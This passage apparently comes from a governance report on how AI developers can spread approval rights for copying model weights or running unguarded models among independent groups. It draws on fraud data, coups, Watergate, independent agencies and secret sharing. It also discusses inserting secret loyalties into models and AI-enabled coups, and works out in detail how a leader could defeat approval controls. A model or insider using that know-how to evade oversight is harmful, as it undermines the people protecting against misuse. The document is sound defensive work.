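The result is very different if the approvers belong to three equal groups, each with its own pressure that arises independently of the others.

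| Approvers | All comply, one common pressure | All comply, three separate pressures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.00007 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.000009 |

Three approvers in separate groups are safer than six, or even twelve, in one group. A company that can't separate its approvers can still help them resist pressure. If better job protection cut each approver's chance of complying under pressure from 0.8 to 0.5, the risk with three approvers in the same group would fall from 0.027 to about 0.007, a larger reduction than adding three more approvers would achieve.

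These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often approvers at an AI company would give in to an improper request, with or without pressure. The general result doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. If the pressure arose only one time in a hundred, the probability that three approvers would all comply would be about 0.006, still five times the probability if they were assumed to be independent.

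The calculation probably overstates how well the controls work in one respect, because it assumes that pressure occurs at random. A leader who wants the unguarded model can choose when to apply it. If the leader applies pressure with every improper request, three approvers would all comply 51% of the time, and six would all comply 26% of the time.

### Fraud by several people

The latest data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) cover cases its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 51% had one perpetrator, 18% had two and 31% had three or more. Frauds with many participants should be rarer than this if recruits were hard to find and decided independently. The median loss for two perpetrators was $125,000, between the figures already given for one and for three or more.

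Forty-nine percent of the frauds had at least one accomplice. If each further accomplice were as easy or hard to find as the first, 49% of those frauds would have had at least two. In fact, 63% did. So accomplices seem to cluster, as they would if the same boss or office culture drew in several people at once.

Other possible explanations are that some schemes need more people than others, and that examiners may be more likely to notice a large conspiracy. The study also has no record of schemes that ended when a colleague refused. A reviewer would need those records to replace the 0.1 and 0.8 in the calculation with real figures. The study supports the idea that accomplices are correlated, but it doesn't measure how strongly.

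Some of ACFE's other findings may help explain why people go along with a superior. Bullying or intimidation was a warning sign in 11% of cases, and ACFE lists it among the signs associated with the longest-running frauds. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Employers dismissed 52% of the owners and executives and 75% of the employees, and 12% of the owners and executives received no internal punishment. Someone deciding whether to refuse a senior manager therefore has reason to fear that the manager will keep their job.

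Accomplices often came from outside the company. Other employees made up 48% of the co-conspirators in the study, vendors 29% and customers 11%. Losses were higher when outsiders took part, with a median of $240,000 for frauds involving vendors and $200,000 for those involving other employees. A vendor who relies on one executive for contracts belongs in that executive's dependence group, even though the vendor is not an employee.

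### What coups suggest about separate chains of command

Some rulers try to make coups harder to organise by setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. An army general can't give orders to the presidential guard, so plotters in the army face at least one other dependence group.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied counterbalancing using new data on security forces in many countries over time and sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, so there is plenty of room for such an effect. De Bruin concluded that it worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for forces to coordinate.

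If that finding carries over to companies, keeping approvers in different departments from talking to each other would help less than making sure each department has something to lose if a plot succeeds. A security team that would lose its authority if others bypassed it has a reason to resist a plot. Being separate on the organisation chart does not give three teams that reason if they would all profit from the same shortcut.

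Counterbalancing also does harm. According to a summary of De Bruin's book on the subject in the blog feature *6+1 Questions* (Duck of Minerva, 2021), it can breed resentment in the regular army and provoke new coup attempts, and attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war when a country has several security forces. An earlier conference paper by De Bruin found that counterbalancing frequently provoked coup attempts, though they were less likely to succeed, Hamilton College reported.

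These effects can offset each other. If half of all coup attempts succeed and counterbalancing cuts that to 30%, the number of successful coups falls only if attempts rise by less than two-thirds. A company that divides approval rights could face a milder version of this problem. Engineers who resent the extra checks may look for ways around them, and a chief executive who feels distrusted may try to abolish the rule early. Deadlock between departments is much less dangerous than civil war, but it could still stop urgent work.

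A more basic weakness of the comparison is that rulers use counterbalancing to protect themselves, and the presidential guard usually answers to the president. A company that wants to constrain its chief executive needs approvers who do not answer to that executive. The coup research is therefore better evidence about constraining rival department heads than about constraining a leader who commands them all. Rulers who divide their forces may also be the ones who already expect trouble, which makes it harder to tell what effect the division has.

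### How long groups keep secrets

Wide approval might also deter a plot because more people could expose it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. He assumed that each conspirator has a small chance p of exposing the secret each year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough. For a group that stays at N people, the chance of exposure within t years is

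L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The part in the inner brackets gives the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so the rate of leaks rises as N grows.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme involved up to 30,000 staff and lasted about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, involved up to 6,700 people and lasted 25 years. A scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI involved 500 people and lasted six years. His estimates of p ranged from about four in a million per person per year to about sixty times that, in the FBI case.

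Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated the largest group that could keep its chance of exposure below 5%. The limit was 2,531 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable.

The coalitions in an access-control review are far smaller. For eight people over five years, the same formula gives a chance of exposure of about 0.02% with the lowest p and 1% with the highest. Even if the model is right, going from three approvers to eight therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of exposure. Much of the deterrent has to come from the chance that an approver refuses or that one of the many other employees might notice.

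Critics faulted both Grimes's mathematics and his inputs. The original equations mishandled groups that shrink over time, so the calculated chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed could fall as conspirators died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this and kept the main conclusions, which rested on groups of constant size. For a one-off event with no new recruits, it raised the number of people at which the risk of exposure within ten years passes 5% from around 650 to about 1,328. A critic in Little Atoms accepted that the error hardly affected the conclusions, but complained that the model was a standard probability curve with "some improbable assumptions plugged into it".

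The objections to the inputs are more serious. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three examples are conspiracies that came to light, and nobody knows how many never did. The headcounts cover whole institutions, and most of the staff may have known nothing. Grimes chose large headcounts to keep p low, which makes conspiracies look easier to keep secret. But he then counted entire workforces again when he tested popular conspiracy theories, including 411,000 people for a faked moon landing. Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough to fake one, if the organisers had hidden it from the others.

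Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst each worked in or for the institution concerned and revealed what they had found others doing. So the number of people who can see what is happening may matter more than the number taking part. A company could therefore let many employees read the log of unguarded model runs, including those without approval rights.

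Exposure may also come too late. Whitehurst sent his superiors hundreds of letters over several years before the FBI scandal became public. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A secret loyalty in a model would have to stay hidden for years, as Davidson noted, but somebody who copies the weights may need secrecy for only a day.

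Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes leaks as independent events. But if every potential whistleblower fears the same employer, whatever keeps one quiet may keep them all quiet, and a large group will keep a secret longer than his formula predicts.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Even a group that includes almost all of a company's employees may side with the company's leader. On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia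 Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees, but nobody doubted that a large majority had signed. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a board member widely thought to have led the move against Altman, also signed. Altman soon returned as chief executive.

A reviewer who had grouped OpenAI's staff by team before that weekend would have found many dependence groups, but nearly all of them acted the same way within three days. Altman's power to dismiss staff can't easily explain this, because he no longer had the job that Monday.

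The staff had reasons to sign other than loyalty to Altman. They told the board that its actions had made it obvious that "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone, so leaving carried less risk than usual. If they stayed at a company that was falling apart, they might have lost their work and any shares they held. The researcher Noam Brown wrote that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and an employee could believe that without feeling any personal loyalty to Altman. Signing also became safer as more colleagues signed, so the 747 names don't represent 747 separate judgements.

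On this reading, the letter shows that employees can act together against the people formally in charge, which could also make them a check on a chief executive. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, takes this view, arguing that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that losing them could be fatal to a company, and that they often care about different things from their leaders. If so, the threat of dismissal is weaker at an AI company than elsewhere, because a researcher with several job offers risks less by refusing. That protection would shrink if AI systems took over the researchers' work, the situation that worried Forethought.

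The letter is poor evidence of how staff would respond to an improper request. Signing it meant publicly backing a popular leader in a dispute over who should run the company, and many of the same people might refuse to help that leader copy weights in secret. But the letter does show that a shared interest can lead people to act together without orders from a single boss. A reviewer should therefore ask what each approver would lose if the leader left, as well as who could dismiss them. If two approvers in different departments both expect their shares to collapse without the chief executive, it is risky to count them as independent in a decision about whether the chief executive stays in control.

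## Dividing approval rights among teams and reporting lines

A company can raise its group count, the smallest number of dependence groups in any minimal coalition, by arranging approvals so that no single department can supply all of them. To do this, the company chooses the few actions that merit wide approval, splits each into stages, gives the stages to different teams, decides which combinations of approvals are enough, and protects the approvers' positions.

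### Choosing the actions

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this rule, nobody has standing access to a critical system. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker to grant it for a limited time, giving a business reason. This suits everyday work, but it does little to restrain a manager both coworkers report to.

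Asking three departments to approve every such request would slow research badly. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, advises companies to classify access by how much damage it could do and to apply the strictest controls only where the risk is high.

A frontier developer could reasonably require approval from several groups for any action that, if misused once, could give somebody power the company could not take back. Copying weights to an outside computer qualifies because nobody can recall the copy. Changing the data or code behind a model that will help build later models probably qualifies too. So does editing access rights, because whoever can edit them can remove the other controls. Reading an ordinary project file does not qualify. Keeping the list of such actions short also helps because approvers will read one request a week more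 carefully than fifty a day.

### Giving each stage to a different team

Simon and Zurko distinguish steps that must follow a set order from steps that need not. Someone must fill in a purchase order before anyone approves it, but if it needs two approvals, they can come in either order. Similarly, someone requesting a copy of weights should first fix which weights will move and where, because anyone who approves an unfinished request has also approved whatever the requester adds later. Security and research can then approve in either order, and a member of a third team can carry out the transfer.

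Dividing the stages of model training among human teams, as Forethought proposes, can backfire unless the teams check each other's work. Suppose one team prepares the training data and another writes and runs the training code. If nobody checks their work, either team can insert a secret loyalty without the other's help, the first through the data and the second through the code. The company now has two teams that could do this, where before it had one. The access formula would have "or" between the teams, when the company wanted "and".

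The company can make a bypass require more than one team by having a team in another reporting line check each stage. The data team can then get a change through only if the checkers miss it or go along with it. The final handover needs a check too, because whoever releases the model could swap the tested version for a different one. The testers can take a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, and somebody outside the release team can compare it with the fingerprint of the weights that customers receive.

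If AI agents do most of the work, each team should instruct its own agents and keep its own logs. If one office could instruct the agents at every stage, it would control the whole process, even if the organization chart divided the work among many teams.

### Nine approvers in three lines

Suppose the company has nine approvers for copying weights, three each from research, security and safety. A flat quorum requires only a set number of approvers, such as any three of the nine. There are 84 ways to choose three people from nine, so this rule has 84 minimal coalitions.

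Three of the three-person coalitions fall within a single line, because each line has exactly three members. Another 54 span two lines, with three choices for the line that supplies two people, three possible pairs from that line, two choices for the other line, and three choices for the person from it (3 × 3 × 2 × 3). The remaining 27 have one person from each line (3 × 3 × 3).

The head of research can get the weights copied by ordering three subordinates to approve, so the flat rule has a group count of one. Of the 84 coalitions, 81 would need a second department, but this doesn't raise the count because the head of research will use a coalition within research.

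A mixed quorum requires approvals from several named groups. If the company requires one approval from each reporting line, only the 27 coalitions that span all three lines can still approve a request. The company still has nine approvers and collects three signatures per request, but the minimum number of lines a coalition must include rises from one to three.

However, mixed quorums are easier to block. Under the flat rule, seven people have to refuse to stop the copying, but under the mixed rule the three people in any one line can stop it, so each department head has a veto. A company that finds this too rigid could accept any three approvals from at least two lines.

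| Rule | Minimal coalitions | Group count | Group count if two lines share a superior | Fewest refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of nine | 84 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Any three, from at least two lines | 81 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One from each line | 27 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Mixed quorums are an old idea. Simon and Zurko describe a study by Nash and Poland of a portable security device used in business, with two separate groups of authorising officers. Each day the company chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed authorisation from one of that day's officers in each group.

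Choosing officers for the day also limits how many approvers a requester can try. Suppose the head of research controls the research approvers, and each approver in the other two lines would approve an improper request with probability 0.1, independently. If the head can ask all three people in a line, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the chance of success in both lines is about 7%. With only one officer on duty in each line, the chance of success in both falls to 1%. The company would also have to stop the head from resubmitting the request the next day, perhaps by treating one officer's refusal as final for that line until someone independent has reviewed it.

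### When the lines are not really separate

The calculation assumes that the three lines have different superiors. If research and safety both report to a chief technology officer, that officer controls six of the nine approvers and needs only one person from security. The group count is then two for the strict mixed quorum and one for the rule that accepts any two lines. A reviewer should trace each line upwards until it meets another, because the quorum does not protect against anyone at or above the point where all three meet. In most companies that person is the chief executive, unless one line reports to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

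Matrix management, in which employees answer to both a department head and a project leader, further weakens the separation between departments. If one approver from each department works on the same project, the project leader may have leverage over all three. The leader needs only this one coalition to bypass the controls, even though the other 26 may be sound.

Someone with two roles, such as a research engineer covering for an absent safety manager, might appear on both departments' lists of approvers. If the software lets that engineer approve for both, two people can satisfy a quorum meant to require three. Even if the software requires three different people, the head of research can still supply two of the approvals from within the department.

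Recent transfers are harder to spot because the records look correct. Someone who moved from research to security last month may still depend on the head of research for this year's bonus and may hope to go back. A head of research who placed one loyal subordinate in security and another in safety would have a coalition with a member in every line. The company could refuse to count a transferred employee's approval for either line until the new manager has completed at least one pay and promotion round. This would block the simplest form of the scheme, but friendship or gratitude toward the old manager can last much longer than a pay round.

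### Replacing whoever refuses

Even a well-drawn mixed quorum fails if the leader can keep changing the people in it. Suppose each new appointee complies with an improper request with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five successive appointees complies is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Each appointee is likely to refuse, but a leader who can make five appointments will probably find someone willing. The leader's real chances may be higher, because leaders don't appoint people at random. If careful selection doubled the probability that each appointee is willing, to 0.4, five appointments would include at least one willing person 92% of the time.

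Dismissals attract attention, though. Suppose that the leader has to dismiss someone before each appointment, and that each dismissal has a 30% chance of prompting the board to step in and end the attempt. To succeed with the *k*th appointee, the leader has to survive *k* dismissals and meet *k* − 1 refusals first, so the chance of success within five appointments is

0.2 × (0.7 + 0.7² × 0.8 + 0.7³ × 0.8² + 0.7⁴ × 0.8³ + 0.7⁵ × 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.30

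The 30% figure is invented, and a board that never hears about the dismissals could not stop them. But the calculation suggests that an approver's refusal is much more effective when somebody outside the leader's control learns of it.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

In 1973 Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor inside the US Justice Department, was investigating President Richard Nixon and others over the Watergate scandal. Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order to hand over recordings of Nixon's conversations. A department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and nobody accused him of any.

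On Saturday 20 October Nixon told the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused too, and Nixon dismissed him. Robert Bork, the solicitor general, was next in line. According to Judge Gesell's ruling in *Nader v. Bork* (1973), Bork became acting attorney general and fired Cox the same day.

The firing needed only one official's consent, and Nixon could keep replacing officials until one agreed, as the third, Bork, did. Using the illustrative 0.2 chance that each official would agree, at least one of three would agree 49% of the time. The two refusals barely delayed Cox's dismissal, because the rules of succession immediately supplied the next official. Bork later said that he had meant to resign afterwards, but that Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department.

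Legal protection was little more effective. Three days after the firing, Bork cancelled the regulation that had protected Cox, and less than three weeks later the department reinstated it in almost identical form. Gesell ruled on 14 November that the dismissal was illegal and called the cancellation and reinstatement "simply a ruse". But he left the new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, in place because Jaworski had taken office on 5 November and Cox had not asked for the job back.

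The refusals probably achieved more outside the department. In a broadcast replayed by Retro Report, NBC reported the following Monday that more than 50,000 telegrams had reached Congress that day, most demanding impeachment. For the first time, polls showed more people for impeachment than against it, according to American Heritage's *1973 Twenty-five Years Ago*. *Learning the Right Lesson from Watergate* (Entin, 2012) recounts that the uproar forced Nixon to accept Jaworski, whose persistence led to a Supreme Court ruling on the recordings. One of the recordings Nixon then released ended his presidency. Entin thinks people who wanted stronger legal protection for prosecutors focused too much on what happened to Cox and too little on what happened to Nixon.

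Nobody can say how much of this the refusals caused. The firing might have provoked an outcry anyway, since Cox had explained his position at a press conference that same day (*An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute*). But the firing was hard to present as a routine personnel matter after two of Nixon's senior officials had given up their jobs over it.

An AI company's approvers could expect less outside help. Nixon could not dismiss Congress, the courts or the press, and the public knew about the firing within hours. If an engineer refuses to release weights and then leaves under a confidentiality agreement, there may be no reaction. A reaction could also come too late. Nixon resigned almost ten months after the massacre, which was soon enough for the investigation to finish its work, but someone who copied a model's weights would still have them ten months later.

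### Protecting approvers from dismissal

A company can agree in its approvers' contracts to dismiss them only for cause, such as misconduct or incompetence. The contracts should specify that refusing a request is not cause. They should also specify who decides whether there is cause, because a leader who wants an approver gone can usually find a pretext.

A recent Supreme Court case offers a model for the procedure. In August 2025 President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. According to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court held in June 2026 that cause for removal must imply unfitness for the post, and that wanting a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. Before being removed, a governor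 must at least get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The Court also refused to let the president remove Cook while her case continued.

The most useful protection for an approver is keeping the post while a dismissal is disputed. By the time Judge Gesell ruled Archibald Cox's dismissal illegal, a successor already held the post, whereas Lisa Cook kept her office during the dispute. A company could likewise let approvers keep their approval rights until an independent panel has heard both sides, with a temporary suspension if there is evidence of real danger. Even if the leader can't dismiss an approver, the leader could still cut the approver's bonus, block a promotion or abolish the post in a reorganisation, so the contract has to cover these too.

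The rules could also require the leader to notify the board before dismissing an approver. The notice should include the approver's own account, since the leader will usually give the board a reason that sounds good. The regulation that protected Jaworski went further and barred the president from dismissing the prosecutor without a consensus of congressional leaders from both parties. Entin considers this legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1926 that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But Nixon's lawyers never challenged the regulation, and Jaworski kept the job. A company's board faces no such constitutional objection and could require its own vote on dismissals. Requiring notice or a vote gives weak protection if the leader chose most of the directors.

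A waiting period before new approvers can act prevents a leader from quickly replacing approvers until one agrees. With a 30-day wait, a leader who needed five appointments to find a willing approver would take five months, which gives directors or colleagues time to notice. The wait also delays honest appointments, so the company needs spare approvers. It does not stop a leader who fills the posts with loyal people over several years of ordinary hiring.

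Counting a vacancy as a refusal stops a leader from reducing the number of approvals needed by dismissing people. Suppose a rule requires approval from two-thirds of current approvers, and four of nine are willing. The request needs six approvals, so it fails. If the leader then dismisses three of the five who refused, six approvers remain and four approvals are enough. If empty seats count as refusals, the request still needs six approvals and fails. If the same rule and a waiting period had applied in 1973, the first refusal would have kept Cox in his post for at least the rest of the month.

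Dividing approval rights works only where the action cannot go ahead without the approvers' consent. If a safety team instead has to vote to halt a release, a leader can prevent the vote by dismissing the team's members, and the release continues. The company should therefore require the team's consent before a release, so that nothing can be released while the team has no members. However, a few resignations or illnesses can then stop legitimate work too, and an approver can gain bargaining power by threatening to resign.

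Rotating approvers limits how long a leader has to win over any one of them, but it also gives the leader new people to try. Suppose again that each of nine approvers, three in each reporting line, has a 0.2 chance of being willing. The chance that all three lines contain at least one willing person is (1 − 0.8³)³, or about 12%. If the company replaces all nine every year, the chance of this happening at least once in five years is about 46%. Staggered terms would avoid replacing everyone at once, but a leader who picks the replacements would still benefit. Simon and Zurko note that the security device in Nash and Poland's study separated the manager who chose the officers from the officers themselves. The device's documentation suggested that small companies could let one person hold both roles, which would have removed the protection against a dishonest manager.

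### Independent agencies as a model

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes combining several of these protections. Independent agencies are government bodies that the president does not fully control, such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on government securities rather than with money from Congress.

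Caputo contrasts this with OpenAI's arrangements as they stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend precautions. The company's leadership then decided what to do, and the board could overrule it. The board relied on the advisory group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive, but the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated yearly, and members had no protection from removal.

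Under the proposal, the board would have to ratify appointments to both bodies, their members would have protection from removal, and the company would set aside funding for them independent of its growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from other work, and still wants outside regulation.

The proposal would improve on the 2024 arrangements, because a safety team that only the board can dismiss is a separate dependence group from the chief executive's staff. It would give the team information and job security, but not necessarily an approval right. If the team can only recommend, the company can act without it, so it doesn't belong to any minimal coalition. The team counts in a mixed quorum only if its consent is necessary. The board also remains a weak point. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman were gone within days, and a new board could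 have withdrawn any protection the old one had granted.

American independent agencies have since lost much of the protection that made them attractive as a model. On 29 June 2026, the same day as its decision about Lisa Cook, the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition regulator, without cause. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*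 (2026). Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history. The Court did not decide whether the ruling applies to some specialised courts and lower-ranking officials.

The ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it does not prevent a company from protecting its approvers from removal. But it weakens the case for relying on that protection alone. FTC commissioners had removal protection for nine decades, and Slaughter still lost her post in March 2025, more than a year before the Court decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

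The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could restrain agencies through voting rules instead. Most of these commissions give the president's party a bare majority of seats. On a commission split three to two, requiring four votes would force the majority to win over at least one member of the other party, so the rule would in effect create a mixed quorum. A president who can dismiss members might remove the two opponents, so the rule should still require four votes when seats are empty. The agency might then be unable to act. That would be a serious failure for a regulator, but it is the right outcome when the vote is on whether to copy a model's weights.

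### What approvers need to see

Approval adds little protection when the approver doesn't know what the requester will do. Someone who approves "production access for two hours," for example, has little idea what will happen in that time. Barrett and colleagues warn against approving broad access, such as membership of a group that can change many systems, when the approver could approve one narrow operation instead.

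Software can restrict an approval to one exact action. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, documentation for a data platform, describes a system that intercepts a protected command and prompts the requester for a written justification. After the necessary approvals, the requester has three days to run the original command and cannot change its wording.

A request to run a model without its safeguards should name the requester, identify the exact weights and code, and list the safeguards that will be off. It should also state how much compute the job may use, when it must end, who can see the output, and whether anyone has already refused the request. Every approver should see the same text, so that the requester can't tell them different stories. Barrett and colleagues recommend tying the stated reason to a record that software can check, such as an incident number. Someone who invented an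 emergency would then also need a false incident report.

A drawback of mixed quorums is that approvers from outside the requester's reporting line are more independent but may not understand the code. A close colleague is best placed to notice that a plausible request makes no sense, but is also more likely to share the requester's boss. A fingerprint can prove that the approved code is the code that ran, but it doesn't show what the code does. Each reporting line therefore needs its own approver who can read the code, or the approvers in security and safety will end up relying on the research team's explanation.

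Approvers also have to be able to say no. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may approve a suspicious request because a manager sent it or is standing beside the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, and having independent auditors check some or all approvals of a given type. These later checks come too late to stop someone from copying weights. The company could instead have approvers answer separately and privately, and hide individual votes from the requester until the request has passed or failed.

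## Giving outside parties a veto

Requiring approval from staff in research, security and safety prevents any single department head from bypassing the controls, but not the chief executive, who can dismiss everyone in all three departments. To make the chief executive need more than one independent group, the company has to find an approver whom the chief executive cannot sway.

The approver could be an employee whom only the board can dismiss, as Caputo proposed for safety teams. This works as long as the board is independent. But a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can replace the directors, and anyone who relied on them for protection then depends on the founder too. A company like that needs an outside approver.

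The outsider's approval also has to be compulsory. If the company adds one outsider to its nine approvers and accepts any three of the ten, the chief executive can avoid the outsider by asking three employees. Requiring the outsider's approval as well as one from each line gives each of the 27 coalitions a fourth member who doesn't work for the chief executive.

### Notice, delay and consent

A right to notice means an outsider learns about a protected action, before or after it happens. A right to delay gives the outsider a fixed waiting period in which to object, go to court or warn other people. A right of consent means the action cannot happen until the outsider agrees.

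The outsider has to be part of every coalition only when its consent is required. Notifying the outsider may deter a leader, and it works reasonably well for actions the company can undo, such as claiming a large block of compute, but it does little about copied weights. How much a delay helps depends on what the outsider can do in that time. Two weeks' warning is more useful to a director who can call a board meeting than to an auditor who can only write a letter.

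A delay often comes with a power to veto, which is weaker than a requirement for consent because silence counts as approval. A plotter only needs people to do nothing, which is easier to arrange than getting them to agree. *Stages update*, by the security rating group L2BEAT, gives an example from OP Mainnet, a "rollup" network that processes transactions separately and settles them on the public Ethereum blockchain. In early 2025, OP Mainnet's foundation could switch off the open system for checking the network's accounts and submit its own version. A security council of thirteen had seven days to reverse a false entry, which took ten votes. The foundation could therefore have bribed four members to do nothing, waited a week and taken the network's funds. If it had needed the council's consent, it would have had to win over ten members.

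Raising the threshold for a reversal to thirteen votes would have made matters worse, because a single silent member could then have prevented it. A high threshold protects against a bad action only when the votes are needed to approve it, since requiring many objections makes the action harder to stop.

L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposes testing whether the protection would survive if the council became permanently inactive. This test also suits AI developers. A right of consent passes because the weights stay sealed if every outsider disappears, while a right to object fails because nobody would be left to object.

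### Who could hold the veto

No candidate is good on every count. The table gives rough judgements, and a particular board or agency could be much better or worse than its row suggests.

| Candidate | Independence from the leader | Competence | Speed | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust members | Good if the leader cannot choose or remove them | Know the company, may not read code | Hours to days | Using the veto in a fight over control |
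| Cloud provider | Leader cannot dismiss its staff, but can take business elsewhere | Strong on machines, weak on purpose of a job | Minutes to hours | Commercial pressure, access to weights |
| Auditors | Weak if the company hires and pays them | Strong if they specialise in AI | Days to weeks | Approving too readily to keep a client |
| Government body | Strong against a chief executive | Varies widely | Usually slow | Seeking power itself |
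| Key holders with no other role | Good if others choose and pay them | Depends on selection | Hours, or by appointment | Bribery, or signing without checking |

Members of a trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can have a duty to people other than shareholders. Most outside directors have no such duty, and they may own shares that would lose value if they used their veto.

Unlike most outside parties, a cloud provider can enforce its own refusal. If the developer's models run in the provider's data centres, the provider can decline to start a job whatever approvals the developer has recorded. But if the developer rents from two providers, the leader will use whichever one checks jobs less strictly. Each provider's consent therefore has to be required for any job on its own machines, and any chips the developer owns need some other outside approver. Involving a provider can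 also create a new coalition, since staff who could read the weights on its machines might be able to run the models without the developer. Outsiders already dispute how much access providers have.

Key holders with no other role have the least to gain from a refusal, because they sell the company nothing and don't regulate it, but they have no staff to help them judge a request. A sensible outside group would mix types. It might include a trust member, a specialist auditor and an independent key holder, with consent from any two being enough.

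### When the government is the threat

A government may be the strongest check on a chief executive, who has no authority over it, but giving it a key could also help a head of state seize power. Forethought names heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In one of its scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. A president who also held the key to the most capable model could do this more easily.

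The company can give a government agency one of several required approvals, so that the agency can block the release of weights but can't obtain them by itself. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because governments can also compel people. If the company, its cloud provider and its auditor are all in one country, that country's government may be able to order all of them to cooperate. The reviewer should then count them as one dependence group when the government is the adversary, even if they count as separate groups against the chief executive.

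Choosing outsiders from several countries raises the count again, though it may conflict with national-security law and gives foreign governments people to pressure. Another option is an approver from a different branch of the same government. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to build the technical capacity to oversee AI projects. An officer who answers to a legislature is not in the president's dependence group, but after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the head of an ordinary American agency probably is.

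A chief executive and a president might also work together. In that case, the group count exceeds one only if the quorum includes someone neither of them can influence. This is the best argument for having key holders abroad.

### Why a key share is harder to remove than a software check

If the company's software checks for an outsider's approval before it decrypts the weights, anybody who can change the software can delete the check or insert a false approval into its records. In the earlier example, administrators J and K could together edit everyone's rights, so they would still be a minimal coalition that excludes the outsider.

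The company can instead encrypt the weights and give the outsider part of the key. J and K could then delete any code, but they still could not decrypt the weights without the outsider's share, which is not stored on any of the company's machines. Canceling the outsider's contract would not give the leader that share.

### Splitting a secret among three people

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line's slope undetermined.

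Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means that the numbers wrap round like those on a clock with eleven hours, from 0 to 10. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Each person gets the height at another point:

- Person 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
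- Person 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps round to 2.
- Person 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps round to 5.

The dealer then destroys the record of the secret and the slope. Persons 1 and 2 can recover the secret by comparing their shares. From x = 1 to x = 2, the height goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Persons 2 and 3 get the same answer, because their shares also differ by 3 and stepping back from x = 2 to x = 0 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

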